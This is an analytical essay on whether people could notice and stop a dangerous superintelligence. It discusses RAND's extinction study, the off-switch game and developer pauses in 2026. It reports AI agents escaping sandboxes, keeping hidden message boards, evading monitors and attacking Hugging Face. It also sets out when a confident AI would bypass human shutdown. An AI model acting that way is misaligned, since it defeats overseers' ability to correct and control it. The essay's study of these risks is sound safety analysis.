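Richards and colleagues think a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its power and chips. They also deny that cleverer species naturally eliminate less clever ones. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them cleverer than plants. But the plants were not in conflict with the animals, so the absence of a conflict between AI and people wouldn't guarantee anyone's safety.

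Critics reply that a system could get human labour as companies and fraudsters do, by paying people, persuading them or lying to them. An electrician could wire a data centre, for example, without knowing who is ultimately paying. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a system could also impersonate people with better deepfakes than today's.

The dependence argument also assumes that humanity could withdraw its services as a single supplier, but the people who run power stations and chip factories work for many separate employers. Hospitals also draw on the same grid as data centres, so cutting off an AI system's supplies would cut off many people's too.

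Deceiving people would also be risky for the system, as the software maintainer's refusal in the British tests showed. One refusal offers little protection, because a system can ask many people. If one person in 100 would agree to help, the chance that at least one of 300 agrees is about 95%. But if one in 100 would report the request, the chance of at least one report is the same. Protection then depends on whether a report comes before the help does, and on whether anyone acts on it.

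Even if nobody could be bought or fooled, the system's dependence on people would protect them only while it lasted. Richards and colleagues predicted in 2023 that robots would keep lagging behind software, pointing out that software benefits from almost instant copying, automated optimisation and exponentially growing computing power, advantages that a mechanical hand doesn't share.

RAND has since described how the gap could close abruptly. Its paper on the convergence of robotics and frontier AI raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Companies would have bought those robots for ordinary reasons, so the slow work of manufacturing them would be done before any dangerous software appeared. Richards and colleagues argue that robots lag behind partly because software can be copied instantly, but in this case instant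 copying would help robots catch up.

RAND offers this as a possibility. In the same paper, RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and says existing safety practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. A robot that can carry boxes can't necessarily repair the machines that make chips, so a fully automated economy may still be far off. But if RAND is right, people shouldn't count on passing a long series of obvious milestones first.

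It would help to know how long a data centre and its power supply could run without staff. If they would last only a few days, and robots couldn't extend that, the dependence argument is strong. It would be much weaker if a power station and a chip factory ran for a year without staff, or if AI agents were found to be hiring people for jobs whose purpose they concealed.

### How hard would extinction be?

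The weapons checkpoint has better evidence behind it, from the 2025 RAND study that the Breakthrough Journal essay discussed. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors. Vermeer's team tried to work out how anyone could eliminate humanity, while other supporters of the checkpoints argument have a general sense that it would be hard.

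Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes three ways the RAND team thought AI might start a nuclear war. A government might put AI in the chain of command, an AI system might trick leaders with propaganda or forged sensor data, or it might seize control of the weapons. The team found no plausible path from any of these to extinction.

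The RAND report was less reassuring about engineered pandemics. As The Sociable quotes it, the report could not determine whether they were a likely route to extinction and could not rule them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them after the people who ran its power supply had died.

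Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move to the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but says AI's role in causing it is unclear.

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

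- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

A system that lacked any one of the four capabilities would fail to cause extinction. This supports the checkpoints argument, because people could concentrate on whichever capability is easiest to deny. But the capabilities are connected, since a very persuasive system could convince people to give it control of a chemical plant. Vermeer concludes in Scientific American that extinction would be immensely challenging but not impossible to cause. He also thinks it plausible that somebody could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

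The study covered only three methods, and a superintelligence might find another or combine them. The RAND report itself notes that a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived.

The report's claim that nobody could heat the planet that much by accident is also weaker than it looks. It relies on the need to hide the work from people who would stop it, but a system that had already taken control would have no such need. Such a system could ruin the climate and kill people as an unintended by-product of some industrial goal, much as the Devonian plants killed animals.

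*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, adds that a system in control wouldn't need to act quickly. It could order some people to kill others, as the organisers of many genocides have done with simple weapons. Losing control would then be the decisive step, and access to advanced weapons would hardly matter. This is a good objection to treating restrictions on weapons as the last line of defence. However, it doesn't explain how the system would gain control, which would also require most of the capabilities on RAND's list.

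RAND also sets a very strict standard for extinction, counting humanity as having survived if 800,000 people remain. Those survivors might never rebuild, and RAND acknowledges that they would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The study gives good reason to think literal extinction would be difficult to cause, but much weaker reason to rule out permanent collapse.

People can take some precautions without outwitting a more capable system. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. Hacking is harder to guard against, but *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that another RAND paper is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence's attacks. Such defences would also work against a superintelligence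 that obeyed a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. But the Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, because the agents got through a barrier that OpenAI had tested.

Researchers could test this checkpoint by having the best available models attack an isolated copy of a hardened power grid. The checkpoint would look stronger if increasingly capable models kept failing, and if inspectors could reliably detect secret production of greenhouse gases. It would look weaker if governments gave AI a role in launching weapons, or if someone discovered a method of mass killing that required less industrial production.

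### The off switch as a game

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has reason to stop them because, in Stuart Russell's phrase, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Earlier researchers had tried to remove that incentive, but at best they made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

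In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot wants whatever is good for her but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, which amounts to disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait, and she will either allow the action or press the switch.

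Suppose first that she always decides correctly. Waiting then gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. If E stands for the average over all the values U might have, weighted by their probabilities, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0), the better of acting at once and switching itself off. Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

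This is because waiting leads to the better result for each possible value of U, whereas a robot that decides alone must choose one option for all of them. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the robot learns about U from her decision. It would learn nothing from a switch that went off at random, like a power cut, and would have no reason to preserve it.

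Suppose that U is either +10 or −10, and the robot is 60% confident of +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot's confidence in +10 is p, and the person chooses wrongly with probability e whichever value U has, waiting is worth 10 × (p − e). The table shows the results at two levels of confidence.

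| Robot's confidence in +10 | Acts at once | Waits, person never errs | Waits, person errs 5% of the time | Waits, person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 5.5 |

When the robot is 60% confident, it has reason to wait as long as the person's error rate is at most 40%. At 95% confidence, that limit falls to 5%. The limit is always 1 − p, the robot's own estimate of its chance of being wrong if it acts, so it defers only to somebody it considers at least as reliable as itself.

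Human error and machine confidence both make an off switch less effective, and both are likely to increase as systems become more capable. A more capable system is right more often, so it has grounds for confidence, but its plans are also harder for people to judge. Someone who can't follow a plan at all and has to guess will be wrong half the time, and the robot will then act without deferring to her whenever it is more than 50% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. A superintelligence might consider every adult as unfit to use the switch as that toddler.

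Erring on the side of caution doesn't help much. Suppose the person never allows a harmful action but sometimes blocks a good one. If the robot is 95% confident that an action is good, it stops waiting for her approval once she blocks more than about 5% of good actions. Officials who want to be able to switch a system off on mere suspicion would give it a reason to bypass them.

If the robot's goals match hers and its confidence is justified, it serves her better on average by ignoring her. The danger is unjustified confidence. A robot that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will act at once and get an average payoff of 2, when waiting for someone with a 25% error rate would have averaged 3.5.

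Later work supports this emphasis on uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. It concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, a robot so uncertain that it defers too often and becomes too inefficient to be useful. Customers would presumably prefer a system that interrupts them less, so commercial pressure may favour more confident systems.

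Designers could also make the system give more weight to harm. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth about −40 at 95% confidence, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Acting without permission would be worthwhile only if the robot were more than 99% confident. But the robot would also have to recognise which outcomes are that bad, so designers would again face the difficulty of specifying what people want.

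The game's largest assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the person. A system with some other goal would have no use for what her decision revealed about U, and would treat shutdown only as an obstacle. The game also assumes that she can see what the robot plans to do, so a deceptive system could make her error rate arbitrarily high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to build a system with a reason to keep its off switch, which is valuable, but nobody should expect other systems to have the same reason.

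Current systems don't settle whether people could stop a more capable one. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs to help the others, while Vermeer notes that developers have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. To measure both quantities in the game, researchers could ask people to judge plans of known quality, written by models of increasing ability, and compare each model's stated confidence with how often it was right. Shutdown would look more dependable if people's error rates stayed low and the models deferred more when unsure. It would look less dependable if people's judgement got worse as the plans got better, or if the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy.

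### After a system has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a dangerous system that had spread around the world. The United States could explode nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid that people need failed. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike.

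Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services everywhere and probably wouldn't work completely, because data can take many other routes. The United States could also release another AI program to find and destroy the first, but this is speculative, and people might lose control of the second program too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable.

He left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which is roughly what Eric Schmidt had in mind in 2016. Those measures may work well while a system runs in a few known places, so the chance of stopping it depends heavily on how far it has spread when somebody decides to act.

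Vermeer's two studies suggest that it would be hard for an AI system to kill everyone, and for people to regain control once the system had spread. If both are right, a failure at the earlier checkpoints could leave people alive for a long time but unable to govern themselves. The RAND extinction study gives no evidence against that outcome, which *AI Survival Stories* counts as existential if people can no longer make meaningful choices.

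Preparation might improve the odds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises built around a "robot insurgency". Participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

Developers could rehearse part of such a plan now. If the company behind a widely used model could withdraw every copy within hours while hospitals and banks carried on working, that would be good evidence that shutdown is practical. There would be strong evidence against relying on shutdown if a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control and kept running there.

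## Do developers and governments notice danger in time and stop?

Swoboda and colleagues place most hope in the earliest of the five checkpoints, the decision whether to build a dangerous system at all. But they doubt that developers would recognise such a system in advance, or that rivals would cooperate to prohibit it. Their main evidence is that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. They argue that if developers could not agree to stop while generative AI still earned them little, there is no good reason to expect responsible behaviour when the stakes are highest.

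The events of 2026 partly test that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models for safety reasons, which no one would have expected from the paper's reasoning. But they usually did so after something had gone wrong, they stopped for days or weeks, and they decided for themselves when to resume.

### How long it took to notice

OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face attack begins two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run used Artifactory, a program that OpenAI uses to manage software packages, to leave a note for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through Artifactory, although OpenAI had not given the agent internet access. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the next alarm did not know that the agents had a message board, or how much it mattered.

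That alarm came on 4 July, when the agents' activity became so heavy that Artifactory stopped working. Security staff blocked a route by which agents had gained extra powers, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the program, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, by which time the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

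OpenAI therefore needed nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, but the 46 days between the first unauthorised use of the internet and the attack are more worrying, because that was plenty of time to intervene. The blogger Mowshowitz complained in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI detected the message board only after the attack. The company's own account is in one way worse, because some staff had seen part of the problem in May, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it in July.

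Other discoveries took longer. OpenAI's agents entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. Anthropic found its breaches by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure, so nobody there had recognised them when they happened. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, at least a month before any developer disclosed an incident of this kind.

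By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of that activity may have been trivial, but the number of organisations suggests that the famous cases were not the only ones. The Australian case suggests that a government may depend on the developer to tell it about such activity.

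All these delays involved agents that made little effort to hide. A system trying to avoid attention would presumably take longer to detect, so the delays are better treated as a lower limit than as typical.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delays in noticing danger and responding to it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that reads a model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

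This would cut the response time from nine days to an hour, but the hour starts only when monitoring detects something. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

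### Company thresholds

Developers can also look for danger before anything goes wrong. They test what a model can do and decide in advance what level of capability requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It gave the model the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing it, as GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

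OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical for almost four weeks by then, so the two days were less reckless than they sound. It had moved Astra's training and testing onto more isolated computers, extended its monitoring to all of the model's work with tools, and kept much other Astra work on hold until it met the new standard. The public version also refused advanced hacking requests. Early in November OpenAI launched another model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

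The Astra release shows that OpenAI uses its threshold to decide under what conditions to proceed, not whether to proceed. That can be sensible, since a model that finds software flaws is valuable to people who repair them. But it is a weaker safeguard than the checkpoints argument needs, because that argument relies on people refusing to continue at certain points. OpenAI wanted to release the model and also judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

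Anthropic's safety policy once came closer to a stopping rule. It committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, given the disadvantage of stopping alone. But it removes the promise when it would be most useful, which is when the race is close and every developer is tempted to hurry.

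Thresholds also depend on measurements, which are becoming less reliable as models improve. METR says its estimates of the length of task a model can complete are unreliable above 16 hours, and OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A developer could cross a threshold without knowing it, or could be too unsure of the result to tell whether it had.

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has proposed basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI regards the measure as its nearest equivalent to an IQ score. The company plans to publish its progress on perplexity even though the information is commercially sensitive.

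Publishing a perplexity figure would help outsiders see how fast a developer was progressing. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes comparison difficult. Later training might also make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, and a threshold for hacking would have to rely mainly on those other tests.

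### What the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic made at least four significant stops in the second half of 2026. The table leaves out shorter interruptions and a summer pause in some of Anthropic's riskier training.

| Developer and month | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run held for longer | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
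| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident, by its own account |

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, the model learns from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. Stopping either stage delays future models but leaves existing models in use.

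The August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The pause was still substantive. OpenAI had also suspended any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It reported great cost and delay to its research. The new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

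Pachocki explained why OpenAI was reluctant to stop for long. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him describing an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI expects similar abilities soon in other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download. If it is right, one company can prevent its own accidents by pausing, but others will still develop the same capability.

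OpenAI's September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, only weeks after the August improvements. This time the company stopped within days. It then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their isolated computers, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

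The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's assurance that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out harder routes, and a capable agent may be able to use an exploit that a person would find difficult, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

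OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. In the meantime, legislators deciding whether to act, and competitors deciding whether to slow down too, could have been relying on a pause that was already over.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer acting on a danger before the public was exposed to it. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company thus gave up a product it had planned to sell. However, the model still existed inside OpenAI, where the Hugging Face attack had begun, and withholding a release does not prevent accidents there.

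### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The purpose was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to the passage about the delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but is convinced that developers now need to slow down.

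UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei promises to wait longer if he is dissatisfied with progress in January.

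This is the hardest of the four cases for a sceptic to explain, because no accident forced it. But outsiders can verify very little of it. A critic who says he has heard such warnings since 2019 points out in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone will decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing new models, one in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more on 9 November.

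The critic nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. He says the prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason. That would be a good reason, but a company has commercial motives for guarding its most valuable property, and better security doesn't make a model more obedient. The alignment work is the part that bears on takeover, and it is harder to check.

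How damaging the delay was is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's share price rose on the day he published the essay, though an important stock index was adding the company at the same time. A Semafor editor has argued that slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs so much more than the last. If that is right, pausing requires less sacrifice than it seems to, which makes further pauses more likely but means the pauses so far are weaker evidence of how developers would behave if stopping were ruinous.

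Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research into more capable ones. Safety and security research is exempt. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

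The Hugging Face timeline suggests that 14 days is too short. OpenAI took 55 days from its agents' first unauthorised use of the internet to understand what they had been doing, which a 60-day wait would have just covered. Neither wait would have prevented the attack, because the agents misbehaved during training and testing, and the rule applies after training, to one use of a finished model.

It is also unclear what people inside these companies want. Lotz recounts an Axios report that some Anthropic employees have come to expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, and see no need to fight to keep it. Amodei disputes the reporting and has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. But if many staff do expect a safe handover, they might not see the loss of human control as a reason to stop.

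### Stopping together

In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the AI industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler called the comparison imperfect because no developer had formally agreed to slow down. Two plans might have a similar effect, however. The White House intended to vet frontier models before their general release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them across the industry. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had also asked developers and governments to prepare for a possible slowdown.

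Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

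Trump, however, rejected calls to slow down and vowed never to stifle AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also disagreed, according to the Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The same article reports that antitrust law could prevent a joint slowdown, because a court may treat competitors who agree among themselves to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

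At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that nobody can enforce in court. The American and Chinese governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Auditors may find what a company has missed, and the channel may stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Both steps could therefore help people recognise danger, but neither obliges anyone to stop.

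On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's reply, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. They would relax the limits as safety methods improve, and require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They go further than the usual case for caution by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

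The two companies differ on who should enforce such limits. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and to let officials block the training or use of models that lack adequate safeguards. He says only a law can ensure that everyone complies. According to UA.News, OpenAI's essay doesn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

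That difference matters because of OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Whether better information would solve the problem depends on what each company wants. Suppose a company values a joint pause at 4, continuing while its rival pauses at 3, a continued race at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If q is its estimate of the chance that its rival will pause, then:

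- pausing is worth 4q
- continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2

Pausing is the better choice when q is more than two thirds. Evaluators, published test results and a record of kept promises could raise q that far, so a voluntary agreement might work.

Now suppose that getting ahead of a paused rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 3q + 2, which is more than 4q whatever the value of q, so the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop. Only an outside penalty or reward could change its mind, and published results would not. OpenAI's statements suggest a company of the first kind, but a company of the second kind would have good reason to make the same statements. Since nobody outside can tell them apart, Amodei's case for a law is stronger than the case for relying on trust.

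Even a binding American law might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, welcomes Amodei's proposals but thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

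Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use about 12% to 23% of that lead, if Chinese developers keep working and nothing else makes up the time. Using the whole lead would allow a delay of a year at most. The United States could delay alone if a year of extra care is enough to make very capable systems safe, but if that takes ten years, the checkpoint can't work unless China also delays.

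Much of the disagreement, then, is about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. That is a fair criticism of the opening of Amodei's essay, and the case for a short delay depends on that opening. But Lifland's estimate of many years is also a judgement, and the incidents of 2026 don't show whether he or Amodei is closer to the truth.

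### Whether small failures teach enough

Supporters of the checkpoints argument can take encouragement from these events. The agents' attacks did limited harm but led to changes that warnings alone had not. OpenAI extended its monitoring, found flaws by attacking its own systems, and stopped much sooner in September than in July. It called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and responded to it as one. If smaller failures keep coming before larger ones, with time to learn in between, developers may reach each new level of capability with better defences than they had at the last.

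That would also be a reason to reject the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 pause. Developers refused to stop when the danger was hypothetical, but two of them stopped once it was specific. Swoboda and colleagues inferred too quickly from the refusal that developers would not act later, when more was at stake. Their argument about cooperation is stronger. Altman matched one of Amodei's promises, and the two companies praised each other's caution, but each chose its own pauses and nobody coordinated them.

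On the pessimistic reading, people noticed the small failures because the agents were clumsy, left written plans and crashed a program that people needed. A system capable enough to wait might give no such warning until people could no longer shut it down. Even many visible accidents would mainly teach developers how to catch systems that fail visibly.

In July, OpenAI's security staff closed the hole they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents found another in three days. In August the company rebuilt its defences, and in September a model got out again. Each repair was probably worthwhile, but the pattern suggests that people learn about particular holes more quickly than they learn about agents' tendency to look for them. If models improve faster than people come to understand that tendency, further accidents won't necessarily leave people safer.

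The optimistic reading is better supported for systems like today's, because early failures do occur and developers have responded to them. It doesn't automatically apply to a system that can hide its intentions. Evidence about such systems would have to come from deliberate tests, such as training a model to conceal a harmful goal and checking whether investigators who haven't been told the goal can find it. If investigators kept succeeding as models improved, there would be some reason to expect a warning even from a very capable system.

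### What would count as a checkpoint that held

When a checkpoint works, the disaster doesn't happen, so there is little evidence that it worked. This makes it hard to tell whether a developer avoided a danger or delayed a product for ordinary reasons and called the delay caution. It is easier to tell if the developer published a standard before it knew whether its model would pass.

A clear success would also require the developer to find the problem before anyone outside the company was harmed, and to stop the dangerous activity. That might be public release if the model was likely to help criminals, or it would be training or internal use if the model was likely to break out of a test. People outside the company would need enough access to confirm that the developer had stopped and that it had dealt with the problem before resuming. If the danger came from a capability that other developers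 were about to reach, they would have to stop too.

None of the stops in the table meets all these conditions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest on timing, since OpenAI acted on a test rather than a victim's complaint, but only OpenAI judged the result. In the September pause, OpenAI stopped the right activity and tested its repairs by attacking them, but it resumed training three weeks before telling the public. Anthropic's delay was early and not obviously forced, but it rests on a standard that outsiders can't apply.

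A more informative test will come in January 2027. If Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule and independent evaluators confirm what improved, that will be moderate evidence that a voluntary checkpoint can work. If it starts without showing what changed, the delay will be hard to tell from a change of timetable. The evidence would be strongest if the company fell short of its own standard and kept waiting while a competitor released a better model.

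## What the arguments imply for governance and research priorities

Each of the three objections, if sound, would support a different use of money and effort. The distraction argument would support redirecting them to harms such as biased decisions and fraud. One possible focus is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced in May 2026 with a version that relies on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But the distraction argument is about the effects of talk, and a technical study of deception takes up very little of a legislator's time. The argument therefore gives a foundation a better reason to stop funding publicity about extinction than to stop funding research on it.

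The frailty argument implies that ordinary improvements should take priority over research on AI takeover. Governments and companies would train the people who use AI, make developers liable for damage, secure computer systems, and reform the agencies that supervise developers.

The checkpoints argument favours monitoring over early restriction. Governments would agree on danger signs, or tripwires, and act when one appeared. Setting up tripwires takes time, so the argument, even if sound, would be a reason to start that work now. The argument also leaves room for some early restrictions. For example, Richards and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

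### What the next million dollars achieves

A funder choosing between these programmes needs to know what its own contribution would add, which depends on more than the size of the problem. Extra money may achieve little on a huge problem if there is no known remedy or every good project is already funded, and it may achieve more on a smaller problem with a cheap remedy that nobody has paid for.

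Suppose that $1 million spent on present harms from AI does as much good as saving 100 lives. Spending the same sum on extinction risk matches this, counting only the 8 billion people alive now, if:

8 billion × (cut in the probability of extinction) = 100

The cut must therefore be 100 divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in 100 million. A number this small is hard to grasp, so it helps to imagine a $10 billion programme in which each $1 million achieves the same amount. The table shows how the comparison depends on what the programme achieves.

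| Cut in extinction risk from $10 billion | Cut from each $1 million | Expected lives saved per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 100 in 100 million | 8,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 in 100 million | 800 |
| 0.0125 percentage points | 1.25 in 100 million | 100 |
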